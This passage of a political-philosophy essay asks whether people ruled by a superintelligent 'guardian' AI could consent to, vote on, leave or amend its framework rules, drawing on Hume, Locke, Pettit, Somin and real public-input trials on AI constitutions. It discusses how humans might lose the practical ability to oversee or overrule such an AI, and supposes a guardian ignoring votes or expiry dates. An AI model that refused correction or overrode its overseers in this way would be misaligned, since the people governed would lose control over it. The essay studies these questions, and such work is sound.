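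Imagining such a choice can still help us judge whether a rule is fair. Suppose that 1 person in 100 is an engineer who loses 10 units of welfare under the computing limit. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these people expects to lose 0.1 units. If scrapping the limit would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which everyone would lose 1,000 units, her expected loss without it would be 10, so she would accept the limit. Ines's version is ten times looser, and each engineer would lose only 2 units under it. It would reduce her expected loss from the limit itself to 0.02, so she should choose it only if it adds less than 0.008 percentage points to the chance of disaster. (Rawls expected people to be more cautious than this and to think first about the worst that could happen to them.) So people choosing fairly would probably agree to have some limit, but to decide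 which one, they would need an estimate of a very small risk, which they would have to get from the guardian.

The exercise is harder for births. People who did not know whether they would believe in large families might still disagree about how to weigh that belief against crowding. A limit on births also affects who will exist, so it isn't clear who should take part in the imagined agreement. People who would be born only under a looser limit would have a strong reason to want one.

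A superintelligence could work out what people would say in far more detail than Rawls did. But if it were confident they would agree, it could also ask them, and it would learn something if they said no.

### States that never asked either

A defender of the guardian can also say that existing states do not rest on consent and we mostly think people should obey them anyway. Hume believed that almost every government began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the revolution of 1688, which many in Britain remembered as a free choice, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. He called the people's consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it was hardly ever the real one. He thought we ought to obey because society could not survive if we didn't.

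France and Japan also fail this test, so it would be odd to condemn the guardian for failing it. But Hume's reason supports some framework rules much better than others. If a rival AI could kill everyone, society might not survive without the ban. Hume's reason would support a limit on births only if population growth threatened something nearly as bad. If Ines is right that the computing limit is ten times too strict, society could survive without the extra strictness.

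The same reasoning would require people to obey a harsh guardian, as long as it kept order. So this reasoning can show that people should obey the rules for now, but not that they should have no way to change them. Hume observed that rulers often consult people's inclinations once a constitution is settled, even if nobody consulted them at the start. Most existing states allow their citizens to emigrate, and many also let them vote.

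### Would a founding vote bind the children?

People could give actual consent if the framework began with a vote of all humanity, but that consent might not bind them. Simmons's (1998) encyclopedia entry, *Forms and conditions*, says that consent does not bind if someone gets it by coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage, or if its content is unacceptable, as when a person agrees to become a slave. If people voted during an arms race between AI companies, while a superintelligence offered to make peace on its own terms, the losers could reasonably ask how free the choice had been.

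Philosophers also disagree about whether even a willing voter could bind herself to a ruler with unlimited power. As Simmons reads him, Locke thought nobody could, because people don't have unlimited power over their own lives and so can't give it to someone else. Simmons thinks she could, just as a promise to a scoundrel can bind, though a duty to fight injustice may outweigh her obligation.

Even if the vote was fair and 90 percent said yes, the other 10 percent consented only if they had agreed beforehand to accept the result. A century later, nearly everyone who had voted would be dead, if people lived no longer than they do now.

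Locke held that parents cannot bind their children by any agreement. A grown son is as free as his father was and may choose which government to live under. Young people therefore consent one at a time as they come of age, and Locke thought this was why nobody notices their consent. Hume replied that each generation could choose its own government if people were like silkworms or butterflies, with one generation leaving all at once and the next replacing it. But because somebody dies and somebody is born every hour, he argued, the young have to accept most of what they find for the sake of stability.

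Hume's reply gives young people a reason to accept the framework at first, but it doesn't make their grandparents' vote count as theirs. If the ban on rival AI is justified to them, that is because such an AI would still be dangerous. A limit on births could be plainly unfair, because the founders could vote for it after having their own children, so that it restricted only people who had no vote. If the guardian's medicine kept the founders alive for centuries, they might also outnumber the young in any later vote.

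Nozick did not think one generation could sign away the next one's freedom either. He wanted the framework to stay voluntary permanently, so if everyone alive contracted out of it, it would start working again when their children came of age. He also joked that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on", in a story where everybody owns a share in everybody else and the young may refuse to join only if they leave. They have a strong reason to join, because they could go to Mars instead, but no settlement there has lasted more than six months. Nozick was mocking democratic states, but people under the guardian would have less choice than the young in his story, because they would not be free to leave even for Mars.

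Locke allowed parents one way to influence which country their children join. A father may leave his land on the condition that whoever takes it belongs to his country. His son remains free, because he can refuse the land and live somewhere else. If the founders had put the whole Earth under the framework, a daughter could refuse her parents' farm but would still have to live under the framework.

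## What does a vote give a person that a move does not?

Residents do not consent to the framework just by staying, so they might ask for a vote on its rules. But one vote almost never decides an election, while a person who moves gets new local rules the day she arrives. The legal scholar Ilya Somin bases his book *Free to Move* (2020) on this difference. He argues that foot voting, or choosing the rules you live under by choosing where to live, often gives people more political freedom than voting in elections does.

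### The odds of deciding an election

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election. This happens only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs its electoral votes. The estimates, made from polls a week before the 2008 election, multiply the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

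Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, argues that a person with only a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding what she may say has hardly any freedom of speech, and that a worker with the same chance of deciding whether to quit his job is a serf. He thinks a voter with those odds of deciding an election likewise has hardly any political freedom, though he allows that a vote is worth something.

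Because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election, voters also have little reason to learn about politics, a problem known as rational ignorance. In a 2006 poll, only 42 percent of Americans could name the three branches of the federal government. In a May 2009 poll, a month before the House of Representatives passed a "cap and trade" plan to combat global warming, only 24 percent knew that the term had to do with the environment. People who do follow politics often follow it as sports fans follow a team, and overrate evidence that favours their own side.

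People who move have more reason than voters to get the facts right, because they live with the result of their choice. In the early twentieth century, millions of Black Americans learned that conditions were better in the northern states and moved there, even though most had very little schooling and southern state governments often tried to keep them ignorant.

### A vote of the whole world

One vote is less likely to decide the result in a bigger electorate. Suppose Ines and 5 billion other adults vote on whether to loosen the computing limit. She knows beforehand only that between 2 billion and 3 billion of the others will vote yes, with every total in that range equally likely. One of those billion totals is a tie, so her vote has a 1 in 1 billion chance of deciding the result. If polls narrowed the range to between 2.45 billion and 2.55 billion, her chance would be 1 in 100 million.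 If they showed that four-fifths of voters were sure to keep the limit, she would have practically no chance.

In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the chance of one vote deciding the result cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that one result is the most likely and that others become less likely the further they are from it. Suppose the people who want a looser limit have a 10 percent chance of winning, spread across the 2.5 billion vote totals that would give them a majority. A narrow win is more likely than a big one, so a tie must be at least as likely as the average winning total, which has a 1 in 25 billion chance.

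A very small chance of helping billions of people can still be worth having. Say 8 billion people live under the framework, and the looser limit would be worth $5 to the average person, or $40 billion in total. A 1 in 1 billion chance of bringing that about is worth $40, which is a good return on an hour at a polling station for someone who cares about strangers as much as herself. Ord points out that the size of the population largely cancels out, because a larger population makes each vote less likely to decide the outcome but increases the total benefit. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued against ignoring such tiny chances, because a person who did so would have no reason to vote or to contribute to many other public goods. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* also defends voting on these grounds, provided the average benefit is at least twice the cost to a person of voting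 and the odds meet a further condition.

Somin accepts part of this. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (2013), he says voting can be rational despite a low chance of changing the result, if it takes little effort and voters care at least mildly about other people and see a real difference between the sides. But he thinks the same chance does not justify the much greater effort of becoming well informed. Suppose Ines is 60 percent sure that the looser limit is better, and that it would do as much harm if she is wrong as good if she is right. Her vote is then worth $8. If she studies the question for a month and becomes 70 percent sure, her vote is worth $16, so the month of study adds $8. Somin says a rational altruist would spend the time on something more likely to help.

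Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (2013), by one of Somin's critics, calls this answer a fatal problem for the theory. It does seem odd for a voter to expect great good from one side's victory when she knows she has not looked into it. Still, Somin's polls suggest that many people vote without knowing much.

A guardian could make study easier by sending each voter a short, clear briefing, but it would then be writing the briefing on its own rules.

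### When moving has no chance at all

Somin's comparison favours moving only where a move can change the rules a person lives under. Ines's vote would have a 1 in 1 billion chance of deciding the computing limit, and her move would have no chance. When his interviewer raised this problem in JB's *Free to Move* (2020), Somin agreed that foot voting "is of little use" if the government you leave can still control your life. He also agreed that a few problems, such as global warming, need a global answer, though he thinks most policies could be more local than they are now. In *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom*, Somin says his argument is not a call to abolish democracy.

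He concedes in his essay that foot voters cannot control the basic structure of a federal system, such as how many jurisdictions it has. He adds that ballots don't fully solve this either, because somebody has to decide who may vote, and on what, before anyone can vote. This is a fair point against a voter who expects to have chosen everything, since even a framework that residents could amend would begin with an amendment rule they had not voted on.

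The comparison with free speech also has a weakness. Each of us can decide what to say because my choice leaves you free to make yours, but if Ines alone could set a common limit on computing, nobody else could. Kevin Carson makes a similar point about smaller things in *Exit and Voice*. A workplace or a local power grid has to run on a single policy, and he argues that without voice, people can only submit or leave. One person's vote is unlikely to decide a world vote because so many people share the rule and have an equal part in deciding it.

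The odds that a single vote will be decisive are also a poor measure of what people achieve by voting together. In the earlier example of ninety people and a bad rule, sixty voted for repeal and thirty against. The result would have been the same if any one of them had stayed at home. But together the sixty repealed a rule that did 150 units of net harm, and no amount of moving could have repealed it.

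### The kindly master

A vote might also be worth having for reasons unrelated to its chance of changing the outcome. One is freedom in the republican sense, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces this idea to Rome, where the law ideally protected a free person's ability to make a standard range of choices as she wished, whatever other people wanted her to do. A slave lacked this security, however much latitude his master gave him.

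The slave of a kindly master may live better than many free men, but he does so by permission and has reason to keep his master happy. Pettit told Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant having no boss. His test for free people today is whether they can look one another in the eye without the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. Tegmark's imaginary residents would fail this test, because they want more say but hide it for fear of challenging the AI.

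Pettit does not count all interference as domination. Suppose you are trying to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. If she refuses to hand it over at midnight, she interferes with you on your own instructions. A founding generation that voted for the guardian might say it did much the same. But you can get your key back by giving a day's notice, while no notice from the residents would make the guardian lift the computing limit.

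Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, argues that a slave whose master leaves him alone may have plenty of freedom in the ordinary liberal sense, but that domination makes this freedom less valuable. That seems to describe life under a guardian that keeps its word better than the view that even a kindly master makes people less free. One reason to value a freedom is that you can plan around it, and residents could plan around the guardian's promises more confidently than most of us can plan around our governments. If freedom under a master is worth less for other reasons, such as having to depend on him for it, the guardian's reliability would not fix that.

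*Digital Domination* (2025) argues for applying the republican idea of freedom to AI. It says the usual division between negative liberty (roughly, being left alone) and positive liberty (roughly, being one's own master) overlooks the kind of unfreedom that the republican idea describes.

### Can leaving protect people from domination?

Republicans usually look to votes, courts and protest to control rulers. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, argues that they have neglected exit. He changes Pettit's story so that many people offer to look after your key, at different prices and levels of strictness, and you can drop any who serve you badly. You would hardly need to explain yourself, because they would have to learn what you wanted or lose your business.

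Taylor applies this to marriage, work and government. A wife who can get a divorce, find a job and rely on a restraining order is much harder to bully, even if she never leaves. For government he uses Tiebout's model, in which moving is effortless and many towns compete. If a mayor there demanded bribes, the residents would soon leave. Pettit rejected the idea that citizens could control a state by leaving it, because he thought a general right of exit would make the law depend on individual whim. Taylor replies that federations let people move freely between states and cities without their laws collapsing.

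He lists three conditions: exit must be legal, people must be able to afford it, and it must leave the abuser worse off. He would therefore pay poor people's moving expenses and make towns fund themselves from their own taxes, so that a badly run town would lose revenue when people left. A guardian could carry out both policies very thoroughly.

Taylor says that when Black Americans left the South under segregation, some southern cities and states cracked down on lynching and improved schooling to keep cheap labour from leaving. But he adds that Black Americans, like gay and lesbian Americans, have won their freedom from local oppression mostly through votes and the courts. A family could escape a Mississippi sheriff by moving to Chicago, but a national law could restrain the sheriff and protect the people who stayed.

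Warren, who is not a republican, also thinks that exit gives people power, though his examples work best for groups that people can leave without moving house. According to Taylor, Warren shows persuasively that members who can quit a party or an association are less open to domination by it, but is highly sceptical that moving house can restrain a state. In a world of zones, Ines could leave a campaign group that bungled its case against the computing limit and take her subscription to a rival group. But for Warren, democracy is about including people in making the decisions that may affect them, and neither subscription would include her in deciding the limit.

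Both arguments support easy movement as protection against a zone's council, but not against the guardian. The guardian loses nobody when people move between zones, so it fails Taylor's third condition. Taylor says that his model loses most of its force at the national level, where leaving is too difficult for most people. There he relies almost entirely on votes and constitutional limits. He mentions secession by whole communities as another possible check, but these designs forbid it.

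Taylor goes further and says that successful exit from towns and states depends on having a voice in the nation. Somebody has to pay for the moving vouchers and stop towns from cheating. Taylor wants the people or their representatives to watch over that system and step in when it fails, but residents cannot step in under the designs with a guardian.

Dependence on the guardian weakens even the local protection. One of Pettit's tests is that people's control over a government must not depend on the goodwill of that government or anyone else, such as an army or a foreign power. Ines can control her council by threatening to leave only because the guardian keeps the border open. By Pettit's standard, she is like a slave whose master protects him from the overseers. The protection is real, and he may be glad of it, but it depends on his master's permission.

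### Would a vote free them?

If residents can move only because the guardian permits it, a ballot would not end that dependence unless it gave them an effective voice. If the guardian could ignore the count whenever it chose, their votes would also depend on its permission.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines a much milder arrangement than most of these designs. Its superintelligence has a limited task, and human institutions must periodically renew its authority and can suspend or replace it. The paper finds that even this arrangement fails Pettit's test. When an official has too much power, republicans can tighten the rules or replace the official. Here the danger comes from the gap in ability between the AI and people, which changing the rules does not close, and a formal power to overrule the AI is not enough if people could not use it in practice. Legislators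 can control a central bank because they can tell whether it has hit its inflation target. They might be unable to judge a superintelligence's work at all, and then its explanations, its answers to their questions and their threats to replace it would all become less useful at once. The paper concludes that we need a new account of what controlling such a power could mean.

So under a guardian, a vote may fall well short of republican freedom, but it could still be better than no vote. A guardian built to obey the result of a vote would be less like a master than one built to follow its own judgement, even if nobody could force either to do anything.

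### Equals under a machine

Other philosophers value a vote because it expresses the standing of the people who have it. Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking comes from a wish that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. He has also challenged Pettit's use of freedom to explain what states ought to do. The difference between being unfree and being inferior hardly matters for the slave, who is both, but it matters a lot for Ines, because the guardian may have power over her without being a person above her.

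The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves. People disagree about what is fair, and each person tends to judge it from their own position, so a ruler's private belief that it has been fair to everyone is not enough. With equal votes, anyone can check that her vote counted for as much as her neighbour's. The guardian might give Ines's interests the same weight as everyone else's, but she would have to trust that it did.

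A defender of the guardian can answer that it would make people more equal than any democracy has. When only men could vote, the law ranked women's judgement below men's. Denying everyone a vote on the framework would not rank anyone's judgement below another person's. Nor would any president or party donor have more say over it than other people. Having no vote on the breakfast hours does not make guests feel inferior in a hotel where all the rooms are the same.

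But hotel guests can go home, usually to a country where they are citizens, and most migrants in the Gulf states expect to do the same. The reply also assumes that the guardian's rules don't come from particular people. If a company's engineers chose the computing limit before they switched the guardian on, a few people decided for everyone else, and a machine will enforce their decision even after they die. Ines could reasonably feel that those engineers stood above her. She would have less reason to feel this way if the guardian had worked out the limit itself, or if the engineers had drawn it up with people from every part of the world.

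*Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on power and AI, helps to separate two things that residents might lose. Social equality, as the essay describes it, includes an equal opportunity to shape the terms on which people live together, even if some never use it. Collective self-determination requires that enough people actually shape those terms according to their values. The essay argues that dependence on the whims of technology executives already harms both. Under a guardian that nobody controls, all humans would equally lack any opportunity to shape the framework. They might still be one another's equals, as subjects of the same absolute king might be, but they would have no self-determination at that level.

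*Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that unequal political power is at best contingently connected to social inequality. The two may occur together in a given society without one being part of the other. If that is right, residents without a vote could treat one another as complete equals in shops, schools and marriages, and the zones would have to be judged on how people actually live there. Residents would still lose self-determination, because that loss does not depend on anyone's status.

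### If the guardian simply governs better

The hardest challenge to a right to vote comes from philosophers who judge political power only by its results. Richard Arneson, one of the best known, points out that a vote is power over other people. If Ines's side wins, her neighbours will live with a risk she helped choose for them. On this view, nobody has a basic right to such power, and people should have it only if this leads to better outcomes.

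The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by people who know best "guardianship" and thought no group of humans could have the knowledge and virtue it required. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and these designs assume it would also have the virtue.

Suppose the guardian would choose the better of two possible rules 99 times out of 100, and voters would choose it 90 times. If the wrong rule lowers each person's welfare by 10 units, letting people vote instead of the guardian deciding lowers it by 0.9 units on average. Many people might think a say was worth that. But if a wrong decision about rival AIs lowers each person's welfare by 1,000 units, the average loss from voting is 90 units each, and Ines's neighbours could fairly object to losing so much for the sake of her standing as an equal. Someone can think an equal say matters in itself without thinking it matters more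 than everything else, so the case for a vote could be strong for some framework rules and weak for others.

Those figures depend on somebody knowing how often the guardian is right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls the appeal to results the strongest case for rule by AI, but says this appeal needs an independent standard of success and a way to notice failure. People can judge a zone's clinic by comparing it with clinics in other zones, but they can't judge the computing limit this way because every zone has it. The guardian may also be the only one able to tell whether the usual measures of success still capture what people care about.

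There is also not always a correct answer for the guardian to find. Even if it knew exactly how much danger each possible limit would add, it would still have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of freer research. Ines and her neighbours may disagree about that without any of them being mistaken. A guardian that chose for them would be acting on one view of how to balance danger against freedom of research, and knowing more about computers would not give its view more authority than theirs.

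The philosopher David Estlund adds that being an expert does not make anyone the boss. American courts have faced a modest version of this problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let its score determine the sentence. But a program is easier to keep in the role of adviser when the judge can form her own opinion of the case. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* leaves open whether people could do the same with an adviser far more capable than themselves.

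## How could residents get a say over the framework, and at what risk?

If a superintelligence only gave advice, people would need a binding way to decide what to do with that advice. Nobody has built such a process for a guardian, but AI companies already write rules for how their systems behave, and several have asked the public for help. These trials show what ordinary people can contribute to such rules and how much power companies have given them.

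### Asking the public about AI rules

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and use it in training. Anthropic's is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) points out that company employees write most of the text, that no democratic process approves it, and that no independent body settles disputes about its meaning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists among its co-authors several of Anthropic's Claude models and Holden Karnofsky, who imagined the waiting room with four doors.

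Anthropic tried a more public method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 proposals.

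Software sorted the participants into two groups by similarity of opinion. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, so the most popular statements were not necessarily kept. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300. If 95 percent of the large group and 30 percent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 75.5 percent support overall but scores only 0.285. If 75.5 percent of each group agrees, overall support is the same but the score is 0.57. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85 percent.

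This protects a large minority with a distinct outlook, but not a small or scattered one. If engineers made up 1 percent of each group, a statement they all objected to could still score 0.98. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and it would look that way to Ines.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and access for people with disabilities. When Huang and colleagues trained one model on each document, the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. So ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot, although the researchers did not ask them to settle conflicts between rules.

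The participants could not require Anthropic to use their rules. The company later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the experiment proved it is feasible for the public to write a constitution, but argues that rules a company writes for itself lack democratic authority, however seriously it takes the work.

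OpenAI tried something similar, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several difficult prompts. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that their rankings matched those of an AI model applying the Model Spec about 80 percent of the time. The differences were mostly over political, sexual and graphic content, and over criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these differences into proposals, then reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting the rest aside. Nobody checked the final proposals with the participants.

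OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. If a guardian did the same, residents would have the least influence over the framework rules. Even so, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes such exercises as helping "to keep humanity in control".

Other trials have given people more time to think. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 where 503 people from the United States and India questioned experts and talked in small groups about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft, but they did not promise to adopt the results, so "public consultation", the term used in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum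 on AI Agents*, is accurate.

In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. These recommendations were not binding either, but county residents can vote out officials who ignore them.

Taiwan came closer to giving the public effective voice. In 2024, after a wave of investment scams that used faked videos of famous people, the government sent 200,000 text messages and brought together 447 citizens at 44 online tables. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, writes in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that the final package of proposals won more than 85 percent support and that the legislature passed amendments within months. The legislature could still have rejected them. Tang suggests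 that an AI company could promise in advance to adopt a code of conduct from such an assembly if the process met agreed standards. This would give the assembly effective voice, in Frey and Schneider's sense, for as long as the company kept its promise.

### Neither exit nor voice

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that people who use today's AI systems have "no exit and no voice". One firm trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and changes the terms at will. Someone who has spent months teaching a system about her work can't take that history to a competitor. Stanger also doubts that companies can supervise themselves. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 and eventually funded it with more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote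 the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

The charge is too strong if taken literally, because people can switch to another company's model or run one on their own computer. But they lose their history when they leave, and while they stay they can voice opinions but have almost no direct power to change the rules. In the United States, voting may help less than they expect. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects the parts of an AI constitution that express a company's values, so the government could make a company publish the document but would struggle to rewrite those parts.

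Stanger's remedy includes small local AIs and a right to move one's history between providers. Tang calls such AIs Kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to a single place. A county historical society, for example, might keep one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers. Its charter would cap its computing power and last three years, after which the AI would shut down unless the society's board voted to renew the charter. Tang would have many such AIs agree on shared rules and leave each problem to the most local one that can solve it, with no bigger AI above them.

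If this worked, nobody would need a guardian, and Ines's problem would largely disappear. But the shared rules would still be framework rules, and somebody would have to act if one community removed the caps on its AI. Tang relies on pacts and expiry dates, much as countries rely on treaties. These seem enough for an archive, but a community that secretly trained a hostile superintelligence could destroy the others before they could enforce the pact.

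### Approving, amending and renewing the rules

If people decide that they need a guardian anyway, they could at least vote on the framework before the guardian takes power. The vote would restore consent for those who voted yes, though not for their children, and would let people find mistakes while the rules were still a draft. The guardian and its makers would have to accept a no vote. They have more reason to keep a promise to do so than any later promise, because people may still be able to switch the guardian off.

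A vote is also fair only if rejecting the framework is a tolerable option. Rhode Island's voters rejected the US Constitution in 1788. In 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state, and Rhode Island's convention then approved the Constitution by 34 votes to 32. People who expected a war between AI companies if they voted no would be under far more pressure to vote yes.

Letting voters choose among several drafts would help, but someone has to write the drafts and decide who may vote. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose in *Living constitutions* a way for a country's citizens to keep revising the rules for a national AI model. They admit that it has the same difficulty, because someone has to design the first procedure before anyone has had a chance to authorise it.

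Residents could be given the power to amend the framework later. An amendment could require the support of 60 percent of voters and 60 percent of zones, so that neither a few huge zones nor many tiny ones could pass one alone. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to change its constitution. In 2020, a proposed amendment to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because most cantons voted against it.

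Zones are easier to create than cantons, so a vote by zones is easy to rig. Suppose a million people live in 100 zones, and all 100 zones want a looser computing limit. If any 20 people may found a zone, opponents need only 1,340 people to found 67 new ones. The original 100 are then 59.9 percent of the total, and the amendment fails. The guardian could count only zones above a certain size, but then a small community that founded a zone to protect its language would have no vote as a zone.

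Letting residents amend the common rules could give them most of what a say provides. They could fit the rules to their own lives and correct mistakes, and every adult could have an equal part in the decision. The guardian would have to enforce changes that it thought unwise. It might do so because its makers built it that way, or because it was unsure of its own values and wanted people to be able to correct them. But if it later refused, people could not make it comply.

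Expiry dates, which Tang would give every Kami, help people who want to get rid of a rule. When a vote needs 60 percent to pass, 41 percent can block it, which keeps a bad rule in force if the vote is on repeal but ends a good one if the vote is on renewal. So expiry is useful for correcting mistakes where a lapse would do little harm. The computing limit could revert to Ines's looser version, but it would be reckless to let the ban on rival AI lapse because a vote fell slightly short.

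The guardian would have to stop enforcing a rule on a fixed date. If it kept enforcing the rule, everyone would know it had broken its word and would start to doubt its promise of open borders too. That gives it a reason to comply if it cares about being trusted. People could also set a date for the guardian's whole authority to expire, but if nothing else could keep the peace, they would probably renew it every time out of fear.

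### Delegates, human and artificial

Billions of people can vote on a rule, but they can't all question the guardian about it. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants such assemblies to have a central place in international AI governance.

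Under the guardian, a lottery could pick 500 adults each year to examine the framework and vote on changes. If there were 5 billion adults, Ines's chance of being picked at least once in sixty years would be about 1 in 170,000. But if 1 person in 100 were an engineer, the assembly would usually include about five, who could explain how the limit affected their work. The assembly would be especially good at finding mistakes. The guardian would have to answer the assembly's questions and carry out its decisions. A guardian that wanted to know where its rules hurt people would have a reason to listen to the assembly, but not necessarily to obey it.

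Beltoft and colleagues simulated what happens when some citizens act in bad faith. Their 1,000 computer-simulated citizens propose provisions, and a committee of 50 votes on them. A lottery among the citizens fills half the seats, and the AI's developers hold the other half. They call the process robust if at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions are harmless in at least 95 percent of runs. The process met this standard with up to 55 percent of citizens trying to get harmful provisions adopted.

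It withstood up to 80 percent bad actors when they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, although an average of more than 2,700 items were then still waiting at the end of a run. The committee could not keep up even with no bad actors.

When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the process almost never failed, but citizens could no longer outvote them. The simulation also assumes that every developer means well. If the guardian's makers held those seats, residents would depend on the goodwill of the people whose rules they wanted to check.

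Beltoft and colleagues would also record serious disagreements in the constitution. Where informed people still differ over values, the text would give a minority version of the rule, and the reasons for it, beside the main one. Ines would still have to obey the computing limit, but a later assembly would have her alternative ready to adopt. Anyone could see from the record if the same group's version always ended up as the minority one.

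Ramsahoye favours a parliament of AIs that speak for whole cultures. Giving each adult an AI representative might serve Ines better, because hers could raise her objection even if nobody else in her zone shared it, and could follow the guardian's arguments more easily than she could. This could also give every person equal representation. But if the guardian built all these representatives, it would in effect be negotiating with itself. Someone else would have to build them, and they would have to be clever enough to catch the guardian's mistakes without being powerful enough to count as rival AIs. The guardian might accept them if it wanted someone to check its reasoning, but it would also decide how clever they were allowed to be.

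### Opting out and getting out

A framework could also let people refuse a single rule. Since 1965, US law has let Amish people who object to insurance stay out of Social Security, as long as they give up its benefits. Ines's zone might likewise opt out of the computing limit if it let inspectors into its data centres and paid for any extra protection its neighbours needed. This would make the rule suit the people it covers and restore some consent, since those who stayed under the limit could have refused it.

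The guardian would have to police many different exceptions. It would have little reason to revoke an exception that put nobody else at risk, but it couldn't offer an exception to the ban on rival AI. Somebody would also have to decide whether a zone could opt out as a whole or each resident would choose individually. If the Amish could opt out of the schooling rules as a community, their children would lose the protection those rules were meant to give them.

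Outside exit would change more. The guardian could leave part of the Earth to a second guardian with different rules, or to none. A person's choice of where to live would then partly reflect her view of the framework, and staying would look more like consent. People could also compare how two computing limits worked. As Clark and colleagues' game suggested, outside exit would restrain a guardian that needed people, but not one that didn't mind losing them.

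Programmers already have an exit of this sort. Frey and Schneider note that anyone with the skills can "fork" free software by copying the whole program and changing the copy. A copy of the guardian with a looser computing limit would be a fork of the framework. But the two guardians would share a planet, so a hostile AI built under the looser one would threaten everybody.

The first guardian would therefore have to tolerate a rival, which its most important rule forbids. If it did, it might keep to the bargain because the second guardian was strong enough to force it to. This is the only arrangement here that gives people a protector without relying on the first guardian's good character. But the two guardians could also go to war, or avoid war by agreeing on the same rules. If they agreed, Ines would face the same limit under either guardian, like Hirschman's customers who switch among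 three makers of unsafe cars.

Residents of a region with no guardian would still be subject to one rule, because somebody outside would have to stop them from building a hostile AI. A local strongman could also close the border. If the guardian outside reopened it by force, the region would be under the framework again. If the guardian did nothing, residents would lose even the freedom to move to another community.

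### What a majority could do with its say

Giving residents a say over the framework could also make the zones worse. A large enough majority could then close shops on Sundays everywhere, when now they can do so only in their own zone, and Ines's forty-minute train ride would no longer help her. In the earlier example of ninety people, sorting into zones was worth more than repealing the bad framework rule, so a say that led to the repeal but ended the sorting would do more harm than good.

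Voters could also weaken the ban on rival AI, because people may forget the danger if the ban has always worked. Or they could abolish free movement. Councils losing taxpayers would have a reason to campaign for that, and if amendments needed the approval of zones as well as people, those councils might demand closed borders in return for supporting something else.

The usual answer is to entrench some rules, which means that an ordinary vote cannot change them. A framework could entrench the right to leave and the ban on rival AI. It could also let a majority hand a framework rule down to the zones but not turn a local rule into a framework rule. Ines's Sunday shopping would then be safe, and a majority could still relax the computing limit. For the most important protections, the framework could require two votes ten years apart, so that nobody could abolish them in a panic.

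But a one-way system could not respond to a new danger, such as a virus that anyone could make at home. If the framework allowed new common rules for safety, a majority that disliked large families could call a strict limit on births a safety measure. An entrenched mistake would also be very hard to correct. Beltoft and colleagues simulate a process in which a fifth of newly settled provisions join a core that nobody can challenge again, though they say a real process might allow some review.

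Entrenched rules also need somebody to interpret them. Honduras's constitution barred presidents from a second term and forbade anyone to amend that ban. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the ban aside, and Juan Orlando Hernández, the president behind the ZEDEs, won a second term two years later. Under these designs, the guardian would probably interpret the entrenched rules. If it decided that the ban on rival AI included the limit on private computing, no vote could change that limit, which is the rule Ines most wants to change.

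### A guardian that can persuade anyone

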